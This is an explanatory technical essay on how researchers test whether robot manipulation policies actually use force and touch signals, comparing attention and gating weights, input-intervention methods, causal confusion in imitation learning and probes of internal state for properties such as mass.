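h = [h_s ; φ h_f + (1 − φ) h*]

where h_s holds the camera features, h_f the force features, and h* a constant vector, learned in training, that stands in for the force features. The semicolon means "end to end". At φ = 0 the action network receives h* whatever the force sensor reads, and at φ = 1 it receives the force features in full. The camera features pass at full strength in both cases.

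A mixture of experts keeps whole networks apart. Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to See and When to Feel*, compared fusion methods on an arm that estimates the external torque at each of its seven joints. In their mixture, one expert receives images and joint positions and the other receives torques. The policy refines random numbers into a movement, and at each step both experts estimate the noise ε that remains to be removed. A small router network sets the weights:

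ε = w_v ε_v + w_t ε_t, with w_v + w_t = 1

Cross-attention gets its weights by comparing vectors. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Visuo-Tactile Fusion with Predictive Force Attention for Dexterous Manipulation*, use it for a four-fingered hand with 120 touch points. Their network derives a query q from the total force on the hand, and a key k and a value v from each of the two feature vectors, vision and touch. With d for the length of the keys, the weights and the mixture are

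α_i = exp(q·k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j / √d)

z = α_vision v_vision + α_touch v_touch

The exponentials in the softmax make every weight positive, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. Suppose that in free air the scaled scores q·k/√d are 2 for vision and 1 for touch. The weights are then 0.73 and 0.27. Contact changes the force, which changes the query. If the scores become 1 for vision and 2 for touch, the weights become 0.27 and 0.73.

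Li and colleagues show the two weights as a bar under each frame of a run. Lei and colleagues plot the torque weight over time, mark the moments of contact in orange, and say their design has "high interpretability".

### What makes the weight rise at contact

*CAAT* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier to decide when the policy shifts weight from vision to touch. The classifier, trained on labelled contact and then frozen, compares the current touch image with one taken before the interaction. While it detects no contact, the policy multiplies its visual features by 0.7 and its tactile features by 0.3. When it detects contact, the two factors swap. The researchers chose these values by hand.

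Their heat maps show attention moving from the images to touch at contact, which they describe as consistent with the intended behaviour. But the attention weights within each kind of input add up to 1 before the multiplication, and the maps show the weights after it. Touch therefore gets a total of 0.3 before contact and 0.7 after it in any network with a working classifier, even if every other weight is random.

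Jiang and colleagues also trained a version that learned its own factors, one pair for each contact state. This version could have learned the hand-set values of 0.7 and 0.3, but its success rate over five simulated tasks was 50.6 per cent, against 69.6 per cent with those values. Training on the demonstrations evidently did not produce a weighting as good as the one the designers chose.

In FoAR, the gate is a network trained on contact labels. A program labels a moment as "contact" if the force or torque exceeds a threshold within two seconds before or after it. The gate can therefore open well before the tool touches the cucumber. This is anticipation in the sense that the predictor has to recognise the approach, but the labels specified the timing. The gate's curve also describes only the predictor, not what the action network does with force. The gate's output, φ, is also used in a hand-written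 rule. When φ is above 0.9 and the sensor reads less than 8 N and 5 N·m, the rule moves the target 6 mm further in the direction of travel. Without the rule, the score for wiping a whiteboard fell from 0.875 to 0.65 (a full wipe counts 1 and a partial one 0.5), so some of the firm contact that an onlooker might credit to the gated force features came from the rule.

Lei and colleagues fix half of the weight's behaviour and leave the other half to training. Their own design adds a correction from the torque expert to the vision expert's estimate:

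ε = ε_v + w (ε_t − ε_v)

The weight w is a learned positive number multiplied by a contact signal, which is 1 if any joint torque exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. This forces w to be exactly zero in free air, so its jump at contact is built in. Its size during contact is learned only from the error in the predicted noise, so changes within a contact may reflect something learned. The researchers also trained an ordinary mixture of experts with the same contact-gated torque features but no forced zero on the weight. Its average torque weight was slightly higher in free air (0.2366) than in contact (0.2286), so the router did not learn to raise the weight during contact.

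The attention weights of Li and colleagues are the most likely to reflect something learned, because training uses no contact labels. It only compares the policy's actions with the demonstrated ones and its forecast of the coming forces with the measured ones. In box opening and sponge flipping, weight shifted from vision to touch as the hand went from reaching for the object to manipulating it. When the researchers removed the force forecast, vision usually kept the larger weight throughout, and average success fell from 93 to 67 per cent. However, the attention query is computed from force, so it already carries contact information, and a simple rule would be enough to make the weights follow contact. The weights also barely changed when the hand turned a cup, which the researchers attribute to the need to see the cup's angle. That may well be right, but if a rise in the touch weight is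 taken as evidence that touch is useful, and no change as evidence that vision is, then no pattern of weights could have counted against their explanation.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine Pinch-Grasp Skills using Tactile Sensing from A Few Real-world Demonstrations*, plot a similar curve for a policy that has no camera, gate or attention. Two arms with soft fingertips pick up a plastic tube between them, guided by touch images and the arms' own positions. The "weight" is a share of saliency:

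W_touch = N(I) / (N(I) + N(J))

Here I is the sum of the absolute scores for the touch features, J is the same sum for proprioception, and N is a normalisation. The touch share rises when the fingertips meet the desk and exceeds that of proprioception when they press on the tube. It evens out while they roll and lift the tube, and rises again once they hold it. The curve has the advantage that no training signal shaped it directly, but it has the weaknesses of saliency scores, and the point at which touch exceeds proprioception depends on how N scales the two sums.

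| Policy | Plotted quantity | What sets or trains it | What a rise at contact can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | touch's share of saliency | nothing directly; the policy learns to copy actions | a change in sensitivity, if the saliency scores are faithful |
| He and colleagues | gate on force features | contact labels from force thresholds | that the predictor learned its labels |
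| Li and colleagues | attention on vision and touch | errors in actions and in forecast forces | a learned change in the mixture |
| Jiang and colleagues | attention after scaling | contact classifier for timing, hand-set sizes | that the classifier works |
| Lei and colleagues | weight on the torque expert | torque threshold for the zero, action-noise error for the size | nothing from the jump; possibly something from changes during contact |

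### Why a weight is not an influence

Even a freely learned weight measures only how much of a vector enters a sum. In the example above, the weights were 0.27 for vision and 0.73 for touch. If the following layers would turn the full vision vector into 10 mm of movement and the full touch vector into 0.5 mm, the weighted contributions are 2.7 mm and 0.37 mm. Touch then supplies 12 per cent of the movement despite having 73 per cent of the weight. A later layer could remove touch's contribution altogether by subtracting a similar signal arriving by another path.

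In Lei and colleagues' design, the weight w has no upper limit, so it cannot be read as touch's share of the output. Their formula can be rearranged as (1 − w) ε_v + w ε_t, which multiplies the vision expert's estimate by −0.5 when w = 1.5. Training scores only the combined estimate, so different plotted weights can give the same training error. If the vision and touch experts estimate 1 and 3, a weight of 0.5 gives 2. If they estimate 1 and 2, a weight of 1 also gives 2.

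In the ordinary mixture, by contrast, the torque expert's influence could change even though its weight stayed near 0.23. At contact, the expert's input switched from a constant vector to live readings, so its output could change a great deal.

Information also reaches the policy by routes that the plot doesn't show. Jiang and colleagues apply their factors after all image and touch features have exchanged information, so the part labelled "vision" may already contain touch information. In the attention module of Li and colleagues, force sets the query, so a change in force alters the mixture even if the touch vector stays the same. A compliant hand that presses on a box stops short of its target, so any policy that reads joint positions also receives some information about force.

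*Master-Micro Residual Correction with Adaptive Tactile Fusion and Force-Mixed Control* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds the visual features back in after the attention step, so vision reaches the action even when attention goes entirely to touch. The gate multiplies the touch scores by a mask before the exponential. A mask of zero makes the score 0, and since exp(0) is 1, the touch feature keeps some weight. Against a single visual score of 1, it gets 27 per cent. A touch feature with a score of −2 would have had only 5 per cent without the mask, so closing the gate with a mask of zero would raise its weight.

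A policy that plans a whole sequence of movements and carries it out without revision also cannot respond to a slip halfway through, however much weight it gave touch when planning. Gao and colleagues describe experiments with Reactive Diffusion Policy in which adding touch to a standard policy of this kind gave about the same performance as vision alone. A design with a fast second stage, which adjusted the movements 24 times a second from live touch or force readings, did better.

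### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language model researchers debated the same question in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace examined networks that classify texts and answer questions by attending to some words more than others. They reasoned that if the attention weights explained the output, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different outputs. The weights often agreed only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving a word out. Shuffling the weights often changed the output little, and for many texts Jain and Wallace could construct very different weights that gave nearly the same output.

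Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Their main objection was that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights one text at a time, with the rest of the network frozen. A network learns its attention together with its other parameters, so training would not produce a model with those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole alternative models to give the same answers with different attention. This worked only partly, and the resulting weights guided a simpler network less well than the originals did. When they replaced the weights with equal ones, the model did just as well on some datasets, and they agreed that attention had little to explain there. They argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one wants from an explanation, and that finding a second plausible account does not refute the first unless someone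 had claimed the first was the only one.

The stricter demand seems to me the right one for claims about what caused a robot's push, since an engineer wants to know what would have happened with a different force reading. But Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with equal weights is still useful here. One version of the master-micro policy has a constant mask, so touch is included in the fusion with or without contact. With this mask, success at moving fragile crisps fell from 93 to 80 per cent, or from 28 to 24 of 30 trials, and the other three tasks lost between 4 and 10 points. In the simulations of Jiang and colleagues, the success rate was 59.6 per cent with a single learned weight that never changed and 69.6 per cent with factors that switched at contact, although the two versions also applied the weight at different stages. Weights that vary with contact therefore seem to improve performance,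 but how much the force reading contributed to a given action remains open.

### Policies that ignore force

Lei and colleagues define modality collapse as a policy's over-reliance on rich visual input and neglect of sparse but critical force signals. This can happen because the robot spends much of a demonstration in free air, where images predict the next movement well and the force channel carries mostly noise. A network can therefore reduce its training error considerably before learning to use force would help much.

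One of their tasks reveals collapse by varying only the mass of an object. The robot picks up a bottle that looks the same whether empty or full, and must place empty bottles on a red plate and full ones on a blue plate. With only vision and joint positions, the policy favoured the red plate, so it placed 8 of 10 empty bottles correctly but none of the 10 full ones. The mixture of experts that had torques but no contact gating placed 5 empty bottles and no full ones correctly. The complete design placed 9 empty and 7 full bottles correctly. Since only the mass differs, a policy that puts full bottles on the red plate as readily as empty ones has not used the mass, regardless of its attention or gating weights.

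The full design's success leaves unclear what its torque expert learned. If a full bottle pushes a joint torque above the contact threshold and an empty one does not, the threshold alone distinguishes them. The policy could then use vision, which favours red, when w is zero and learn a fixed preference for blue when w is nonzero. Testing bottles with several fill levels, all producing torques above the threshold, would show whether the policy relies on this shortcut or responds to the amount of torque.

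Poor results with force do not always mean collapse, where the policy ignores the force input. A policy that ignored torque should do about as well as one without it, but simple concatenation placed only 3 of 20 bottles, against 8 for vision alone. Twenty trials is a small sample, but the failures included inaccurate grasps and stray paths, which the researchers blame on torque noise during free motion. He and colleagues saw something similar when they fed force into their policy alongside the visual inputs, without a gate. The robot picked up the eraser, a step that comes before any wiping, in 17 of 20 trials instead of all 20.

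Li and colleagues found the opposite imbalance. A policy that concatenated vision and touch matched the demonstrated finger positions most closely in training, but it succeeded in 40 per cent of trials, compared with 73 per cent for vision alone. They suspect that it had memorised touch patterns, which are similar across demonstrations, while object positions vary.

Some remedies change how the network is trained. FACTR, described by Lei and colleagues, degrades the camera images on a schedule during training so that the network has to rely on force data, which raised success on unfamiliar objects by up to 40 per cent. The force forecast of Li and colleagues serves a similar purpose. Manually raising the weight on touch is less certain to work, because the network can still learn a touch vector that hardly varies with force.

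### What retraining without force can show

Most evidence that force matters comes from training a second policy without it. Chen and colleagues did this for six tasks with 30 trials each. Their policy with force and torque from each finger fully opened an earphone case in 17 trials, which they report as a gain of 1,600 per cent over the camera alone. This implies that the camera-only policy succeeded once. For unscrewing a nut, the gain was 136 per cent. A third policy received only a contact signal for each finger, which switched on above 0.55 N, and did worse than the full force policy on every task.

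In the weight plots, a curve that rises at contact marks the same event as the on-off signal, which alone was little use to these policies. The size and direction of the force helped them. So the statement "the policy attends to touch during contact" can be true and still omit the information that the action needed.

The same researchers also measured physically how much force matters in each task. They replayed human demonstrations while varying the factor that converts a measured force into a deeper target, and noted the range over which the replay still worked. The three tasks with the narrowest ranges were also the three where the networks gained most from force input. Six tasks make a small sample, but the physical measure doesn't involve a network.

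Gao and colleagues report results for a larger policy, ForceVLA, a VLA that uses a small mixture of experts to combine a six-axis force reading from the wrist with visual and language features. It averaged 60.5 per cent success over five contact-rich tasks, compared with 37.3 per cent without force and 40.2 per cent with force simply appended to the joint readings. Both versions that used force had the same sensor, so most of the gain came from where the reading entered the network.

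Such comparisons, like the noise experiment of Parés-Morlans and colleagues, show what a channel adds to learning, but they can understate or overstate how much a particular trained policy relies on that channel. A policy trained without force may succeed just as often by learning a substitute, such as watching a foam pad compress, but the policy trained with force might still need its sensor. Conversely, force can help mainly during training. On the sponge task of Li and colleagues, success rose from 7 to 9 of 10 trials when the policy was trained to predict future force instead of present force. This change added no force reading to the finished policy, and neither policy used its prediction to guide attention during the run.

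Mao and colleagues provide both kinds of evidence. A policy trained and tested with a frozen touch image moved the arms straight to their final pose without gripping the tube, so five demonstrations were not enough to learn the task from arm positions alone. We can infer little from this about how the successful policy used touch. When the researchers knocked the tube out of the successful policy's grip, the arms went back and started again, which none of the demonstrations had shown. There was no camera, so information about the dropped tube could reach the network only through touch or the arms' own positions. This is better evidence than the saliency curve because the researchers made a physical change and the same network responded to it.

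### Checking one policy

Testing the weight plot for the box-pushing policy first requires an independent record of contact. The policy's own force threshold can't provide that record if it also sets the weight. With a conductive strip on the box and a wire to the rod, contact would close a circuit. The experimenter should vary the starting distance so that contact doesn't always occur at the same point in the run. In some runs, the experimenter should also place a clear plastic block in front of the box so that the rod meets resistance before the images suggest it will.

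The next step is to compare when the weight rises with when contact begins in each run. A weight that rises before contact cannot be driven by live force. It follows the images, the arm's position or, in a gate like that of He and colleagues, labels with a two-second margin. If the weight stays low when the rod hits the plastic and rises only near the visible box, it follows vision.

Next, the experimenter disables the force channel in the same network, without retraining. Readings recorded in free air are a better replacement than zeros, because a sensor that carries a gripper may never read zero. The experimenter keeps the images, joint readings and starting random numbers the same, and compares the next commanded displacement, before a different movement changes what the camera sees. If force also drives the gate, the experimenter needs to run the test twice, once with the gate free to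 respond and once with it held at its recorded value. Otherwise, a change in the action could come from the gate closing rather than from the missing force features.

If the weight rises at contact but the displacement stays the same, the action did not depend on the force reading at that moment, so the plot does not explain the push. If the displacement changes while the weight stays flat, the force reading affects the action through a route that the plot does not show. The size of the change also corresponds to a physical force. In the box example, a target 1 cm deeper adds 3 N to the push on a motionless box, about half the force needed to start it sliding.

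## Changing the inputs to see what moves the action

Disabling a force channel intervenes on a policy's inputs, so the measured change in the action is an observed effect, unlike a saliency score or an attention weight. Such tests matter especially for policies trained on human demonstrations, because a policy can have a low error on recorded data without responding to the same things as the demonstrators did.

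### Learning the wrong cue

Causal confusion occurs when a policy learned from an expert's demonstrations treats something that accompanies the expert's action as its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The camera image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking when the light is on matches the recordings almost perfectly, so the network learns to do that. On the road it doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after braking. A network of the same design drives well when it is trained with the dashboard covered.

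De Haan and colleagues produced the effect in three Atari games by printing the previous move on the screen as a small number. In Pong, a network given the number predicted the expert's moves in unseen recordings better than a network without it, but played worse. They also cite a driving simulator test in which a network given the car's past positions predicted the driver better but collided nearly twice as often (6.5 against 3.4 times on average). A policy can therefore have lower error on held-out recordings and still perform worse.

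Their remedy is to train one policy with a switch on every input variable, try different settings in the game, and keep the setting that earns the most reward. In Pong, this left the ball and paddles on and the number off. The method depends on each variable standing for a separate thing. When the researchers deliberately mixed the variables of a simpler task, the results got worse.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot that has to pull a book from a shelf with either a horizontal or a vertical motion, depending on whether another book is lying on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls coincided with a white background. When tested against white, the policy succeeded in only 44 per cent of trials, often pulling horizontally and bringing down the upper book. One diagnostic method, which trains classifiers to tell failed states from successful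 ones, wrongly identified the upper book as a cause of the failures. Another traced them to the demonstrations that combined horizontal pulling with white. After the researchers rebalanced the demonstrations, success rose to 84 per cent.

Later work found false cues in many places. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on the previous action, which a network can often infer from a history of observations and repeat. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) identify false cues by varying the starting state, without querying the expert again. They prove that their method never removes a true cause under certain assumptions, and demonstrate the method on two simple control systems. However, *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) notes that permanently discarding an input can remove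 information that other tasks need.

Sometimes the policy needs an extra input. In *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (2025), adding force sensing made a robot gentler when pulling objects out of a crowded space. The researchers suspect that the policy without force sensing had learned to rely on irrelevant factors, because the demonstrators had been reacting to force.

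However, a force reading can also result from the demonstrator's earlier actions, like the brake light. When a demonstrator pushes a box through an impedance controller, the measured force depends on how far beyond the box's surface the target position already lies. High force therefore predicts that the demonstrator will keep pushing, and a network can learn to push when the force is high. An input test would correctly find that this policy relies on force, but the policy might still fail to start a push, because there is no contact force until it does.

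### Blurring parts of the image

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, test which parts of a camera image affect a VLA's next action. Their Interventional Significance Score (ISS) starts from the action a* that the network gives for the original image. The procedure then makes N copies of the image, each with a random mask on a 7 × 7 grid. The mask keeps each part of the grid sharp with probability p and replaces the rest with a blurred version. The network gives an action a_k for each copy, and the score of patch i is

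S_i = (1 / N(1 − p)) Σ_k (1 − m_ik) ‖a_k − a*‖²

where m_ik is 1 if copy k keeps the patch sharp and 0 if it blurs the patch. The sum therefore collects the squared changes in action from the copies that blur patch i, and the division turns it into an average.

Zhang and colleagues use 100 copies with p at 0.3, so about 70 per cent of a typical copy is blurred. They call 0.3 the "masking ratio", but in the formula it is the share of the image that stays sharp. Computing one map takes 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.08 seconds for a single action.

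Blurring so much at once can give a high score to a patch that has no effect on the action. Suppose that only the patch showing the tip of the rod affects the action, and that blurring it always causes a squared change of 4. The tip gets a score of 4, but a patch of wall with no effect gets 2.8, because 70 per cent of the copies that blur the wall also blur the tip. Zhang and colleagues correctly point out that a constant offset leaves the ranking intact, and the tip does rank first, but the wall's score still comes from the tip's effect. With only 100 copies, chance can also reorder patches whose true scores are close.

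The squared change stands in for something else. In the definition, ISS is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here the two distributions are over actions, with and without the patch. If both are Gaussian with the same fixed spread σ in every direction, and their means are μ₁ and μ₂, the divergence is

D = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / 2σ²

so ranking patches by squared change is the same as ranking them by divergence.

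π0.5, the policy that Zhang and colleagues tested, starts from random numbers instead of outputting a Gaussian, so it can represent several distinct ways of doing a task. Suppose it is equally likely to steer the rod 5 cm to the left or 5 cm to the right of an obstacle, and blurring a patch makes it always go left. The measured change is zero if the original sample went left and 10 cm if it went right, so the score depends on which random numbers the experimenter drew. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires a single dominant course of action, and they show recorded paths from four tasks that cluster around one.

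### Counting the background as a mistake

To turn the map into a measure of bad habits, Zhang and colleagues divide each image into the robot, the things that support the task (objects, table, rack), and nuisance regions such as walls, reflections and distractor objects. The Nuisance Mass Ratio is the share of the highest-scoring patches that fall in nuisance regions:

NMR@k = average of |H_k ∩ Ω| / |H_k|

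H_k is the set of highest-scoring patches at a cut-off of k per cent, Ω is the nuisance region, and vertical bars denote the number of patches in a set. If 3 of the top 10 patches lie on the wall, the ratio for that image is 0.3.

They trained π0.5 on 18 simulated tasks and tested it on those and 23 new ones, with 25 trials per task for each of five random seeds. It succeeded in 59 per cent of trials on the familiar tasks and 24 per cent on the new ones. With a cut-off of 10 per cent, the correlation between NMR and a task's success rate was −0.77, the strongest across the five cut-offs they tried. At that cut-off, NMR accounts for about 59 per cent of the variation in success rates.

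It is less clear whether the correlation shows that background cues cause poor generalisation, because it compares different tasks. Three of the familiar tasks, all of which require precise contact, had a success rate of zero: fitting a ring on a peg, placing cups on a holder and putting shapes in a sorter. By contrast, the robot pulled a USB stick out of a computer in 98 per cent of trials, although that task was new. Tasks that need precision may also involve small objects, so the background fills more of the image and even a random map would score a higher NMR. A better test would keep the task fixed, change the wall, and see whether policies or trials with a high NMR fail more often.

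The researchers also compared ISS with attention maps and with the size of each patch's internal feature vector. They altered the nuisance regions in 1,000 episodes and checked whether larger changes in each map accompanied larger changes in the action. Over three kinds of alteration, the correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for ISS, 0.49 to 0.64 for attention and 0.33 to 0.47 for vector size. ISS had an advantage in this test because it is calculated from changes in the action, and one of the alterations used the same random blurring. The attention weights came from the last layer of the image encoder, before the image features were combined with the instruction or reached the part of the network that produces actions. Attention from a later layer would have been a harder comparison for ISS.

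Zhang and colleagues interpret high scores in the background as a sign of "spurious correlations rather than physical causality". The measure can't separate the two, because the experimenter decides which regions are physical before the test begins, and the test then measures where the policy is sensitive. In the example of the red and blue boxes, a policy that sets its push by the colour red relies on pixels inside the box. The box is a task object, so the policy could have an NMR of zero while ignoring the weight. The researchers also count reflections as nuisance, yet a moving reflection on a soft surface can show that the surface is giving way under the tool.

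Masking also can't change an object's mass, so a blurred 2 kg box still has a mass of 2 kg. To test whether the policy responds to weight, an experimenter has to change the load or a signal that carries information about it, and π0.5 receives no force readings. The evaluation is offline, so no robot carries out the action the network proposes for each blurred image, and the effect on the box remains unknown.

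Scores of this kind can still improve a policy. *ActGaze* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) masks whole camera views and blurs small regions, then measures how much worse π0.5 predicts the demonstrated action. It trains a small network to predict which regions matter and uses the network's output to guide the policy's attention. On four real tasks (inserting a straw, inserting a hose, joining LEGO pieces and plugging in a connector), average success rose from 77.0 to 91.5 per cent. Agreement between the policy's attention and regions that people had marked as relevant rose from 16.3 to 35.7 per cent. But if a policy had learned to use the white background behind a bookshelf, blurring the background would also increase its error, and this training could strengthen its reliance on that false cue.

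### Following the change to the end of the run

In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) had the robot act on altered inputs and checked whether it still completed the task. They tested OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA that plans eight actions at a time, on 30 simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The model's inputs are a fixed camera, a wrist camera, proprioception and an instruction.

For each task, they took one successful run and divided it into three to six phases at the points where the robot's actions changed most. Each block is one of the four inputs during one phase, so a task with five phases has 20 blocks. To remove a block, they replaced the image or joint readings with an average, or the instruction with an empty string. The simulator then continued from wherever the altered action had taken the arm, and later observations came from that new state.

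Removing one block at a time can miss inputs that substitute for each other. If either camera is enough to finish a task, removing one alone changes nothing, and both appear useless. Kim and Park therefore use Shapley values, which average a block's contribution over many orders of adding the blocks. In the two-camera case, whichever camera comes first raises success from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.5. An exact calculation for 20 blocks would need over a million combinations, so Kim and Park sample 128 orders instead, which takes 2,688 runs per task.

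In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed at least once from one phase to the next. In one group of tasks, the wrist camera mattered most early and proprioception later. In another, the instruction mattered early, presumably because it identifies the goal. The inputs ranked in a fairly similar order whether the researchers replaced them with averages, grey, blur or noise (rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.82).

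Two tests then check whether the rankings identify the blocks a run needs to succeed. The deletion test replaces the top one to five blocks and measures how much success falls. The insertion test keeps only those blocks and measures how much success returns. In both tests, a higher score means a better ranking.

| How blocks were ranked | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values over the whole run | 0.810 | 0.104 |
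| Shapley values within each phase | 0.796 | 0.082 |
| Removing one block at a time | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Change in the immediate action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Ranking by contribution to success over the whole run did better than ranking by the immediate action, and the difference was statistically clear on both tests. Its advantage over Shapley values calculated within each phase was not statistically clear. The insertion scores are low throughout because a few blocks are rarely enough to complete a task.

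An input change's effect on one action can differ from its effect on success because the robot can correct itself. If a blurred image sends the hand 10 mm off course in free air, the next image shows the error and the policy can steer back. During contact, a much smaller change may determine whether the task succeeds. For example, a push of 6 N is just enough to move the 2 kg box. If the controller's target is 1 mm less deep, the push falls to 5.7 N and the box doesn't move. The harmless 10 mm error is a hundred times larger in squared displacement than the 1 mm change that kept the box from moving.

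Kim and Park measured this kind of compensation by comparing the hand's path with the task's outcome. They studied pairs of blocks that seemed redundant because the later one contributed more when the earlier one was missing. After they removed the earlier block, the hand's average distance from the original path grew from 2.4 to 10.5 cm. Yet in 81 per cent of the redundant pairs that met their criteria, the later input helped the robot still complete the task, and in 63 per cent it did so without bringing the hand closer to the original path. A test that tracked only the path would have counted these cases as damage.

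They also report that the later block's average contribution rose 3.3-fold, from 0.025 to 0.082, when the earlier one was missing. This increase is partly due to selection, since they calculated it on pairs chosen because they showed that pattern. A smaller set of pairs still showed it in fresh runs, though less consistently than pairs whose blocks worked better together.

The results cover one policy in simulation, with phases taken from a single successful run per task. The phase boundaries stay at fixed times, so if a missing image delays the grasp, a block labelled "lifting" may cover part of the grasp. Success is a yes-or-no measure, so a push of 6 N and a push of 15 N count the same if both leave the box on its mark. An input that only helps keep the force low would therefore get no credit.

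### Readings that no contact could produce

The replacements in these experiments often contradict the rest of the scene. When Kim and Park replace proprioception with an average, the joint readings no longer match the arm position shown in the camera images. A change in behaviour may then come from the lost information or from the contradiction.

Researchers studying game-playing networks raised this problem years earlier. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain networks trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). Only three of 46 claims came with further experimental evidence. The researchers objected that blurring or masking pixels creates images the game would never produce, so they changed the state of the game instead and had the game render the new screen.

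Atrey and colleagues tested a popular claim, based on high saliency at a tunnel through the wall of bricks in Breakout, that a network had learned to aim there. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel remained but its saliency changed. In Amidar, a maze game, they altered the displayed score. Some alterations made the network play much worse but hardly changed the score's saliency. Saliency also didn't rise when they moved an enemy closer to the player. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which then need to be tested by experiment.

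A robot's force and vision inputs also have to agree with each other. Suppose the rod has visibly pressed 1 cm into the box's foam padding, which pushes back with 3 N. If the experimenter sets the force channel to zero, the network receives an image of dented foam along with a force reading of zero. This combination probably never appeared in training, so a large change in the network's action may be a reaction to the novelty. A small change is also ambiguous, because a network trained with occasional sensor dropouts may respond to the zeros by relying on its cameras. Neither result shows much about how the network uses force when the sensor works.

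Replayed readings are a better replacement. *PredTac* (2026), which trains policies on touch signals predicted from the cameras and the robot's state, tests those signals by both replacing and removing them. In the box task, mechanics determines which replays are allowed. A picture of the motionless rigid box doesn't show how hard the hand is pushing, so readings recorded at 1 N can replace readings recorded at 5 N, but readings recorded at 8 N can't, because the box would be moving. If the policy also receives its own earlier commands, those have to match the replayed force, since the controller ties the force to the depth of the target. Each replay is valid for only one action, because the hand then moves and the recorded readings no longer match what it is touching.

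A force sensor can freeze, drift by a newton or lose its connection, and the robot then receives readings that contradict the actual contact. Testing these faults shows what the robot would do if its sensor failed. It is weaker evidence about normal operation, because a policy can respond strongly to a frozen signal and still make little use of a live one. Small drifts give better evidence about normal operation. If adding 1 N to every reading makes the policy set its target slightly shallower, and adding 2 N has about twice the effect, the response is probably part of ordinary control.

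Re-simulation follows the example of Atrey and colleagues. The experimenter changes the state of the simulated world, for instance by making the foam softer, and the simulator works out new images, joint readings and forces together. Nothing in the input conflicts, and the run can continue to its end. But several channels now change at once, so the experiment doesn't reveal which of them moved the action, and any error in the simulator's contact law enters the result. (Changing friction or mass on a real table avoids the second problem.)

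Simulation and replay work well together here. The experimenter can simulate pushes of 1 N and 5 N on the same motionless box, check that the images and joint readings match, and swap only the force readings. If the starting random numbers are also the same, any difference in the next displacement must come from the force channel, and a real contact could have produced either input.

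## Reading mass, stiffness and friction from a network's internal state

Swapping the force readings from two pushes on the same motionless box shows whether the force channel affects the robot's next displacement, but not what intermediate quantities the network computes from those readings, such as the box's mass. To look for a quantity like mass, researchers train a probe, a small model that estimates it from the network's internal activations.

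### What a probe measures

Suppose an experimenter runs the box-pushing policy on many boxes of known mass, leaves its weights unchanged, and saves the activations of one layer shortly after contact. With h for that list of numbers, a linear probe estimates the mass as

m̂ = w·h + b

The experimenter chooses w and b to make the squared errors small, usually with a penalty on large weights (ridge regression), because there may be more activations than runs. The usual score on new runs is

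R² = 1 − Σ(m_i − m̂_i)² / Σ(m_i − m̄)²

where m̄ is the average mass. For boxes of 1, 2 and 3 kg, estimates of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 kg give an R² of 0.75. A probe that answers 2 kg every time scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0.

The experimenter has to test the probe on whole episodes that were left out of its training data. If the experimenter instead holds out random moments from every push, the training data contain neighbouring moments of the same push, and the probe can score well by matching them. Training the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the score comes from the inputs alone. Layers with random weights alter a force reading but seldom erase it, so a probe can often recover the reading from a network that has learned nothing.

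Hewitt and Liang introduced another check, the control task, for language models in 2019. In a robot version, the experimenter gives each box an arbitrary number and trains the same kind of probe to predict that number across different pushes. If the probe succeeds, it is flexible enough to memorise individual boxes, so its success in predicting mass on those boxes is weaker evidence that the network represents mass. Testing the probe on boxes with new masses also guards against memorisation.

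A low score may mean that the sensors did not register the property at all. Training a separate estimator directly on the recorded sensor data helps check this, because it gives an idea of how much information about the mass the data contained.

### A robot hand and a walking robot

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes a policy that OpenAI trained to turn a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand. The policy trained in a simulator that varied the cube's size and mass, gravity and many other settings. It had a recurrent memory, a set of numbers that it carried from one time step to the next. OpenAI trained a small nonlinear probe to predict from this memory whether a setting was above or below its average.

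At the start of a run, the probe predicted the cube's size little better than chance. After a few seconds of handling, it was right more than 80 per cent of the time in simulated environments that the researchers had not used to fit it. When the probe had to choose among eight size ranges, the uncertainty fell from 3 bits to about 2, roughly the effect of ruling out four of eight equally likely ranges.

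Accuracy for mass was only 50 to 60 per cent, and guessing would give 50. The researchers suggest that a cube's mass affects the turning of a face less than its size does. A second policy, which tossed a plain block around to reorient it, stored more about mass, which supports their explanation. But they did not estimate how much the policy's observations revealed about mass, so accuracy could also have been low because the policy observed little about it. Accuracy for size ranged from 68 to 83 per cent across policies with more and less varied training, but the researchers did not include an untrained policy in the comparison. Even an untrained network would probably have retained some information about size, because fingers stand further apart around a larger cube.

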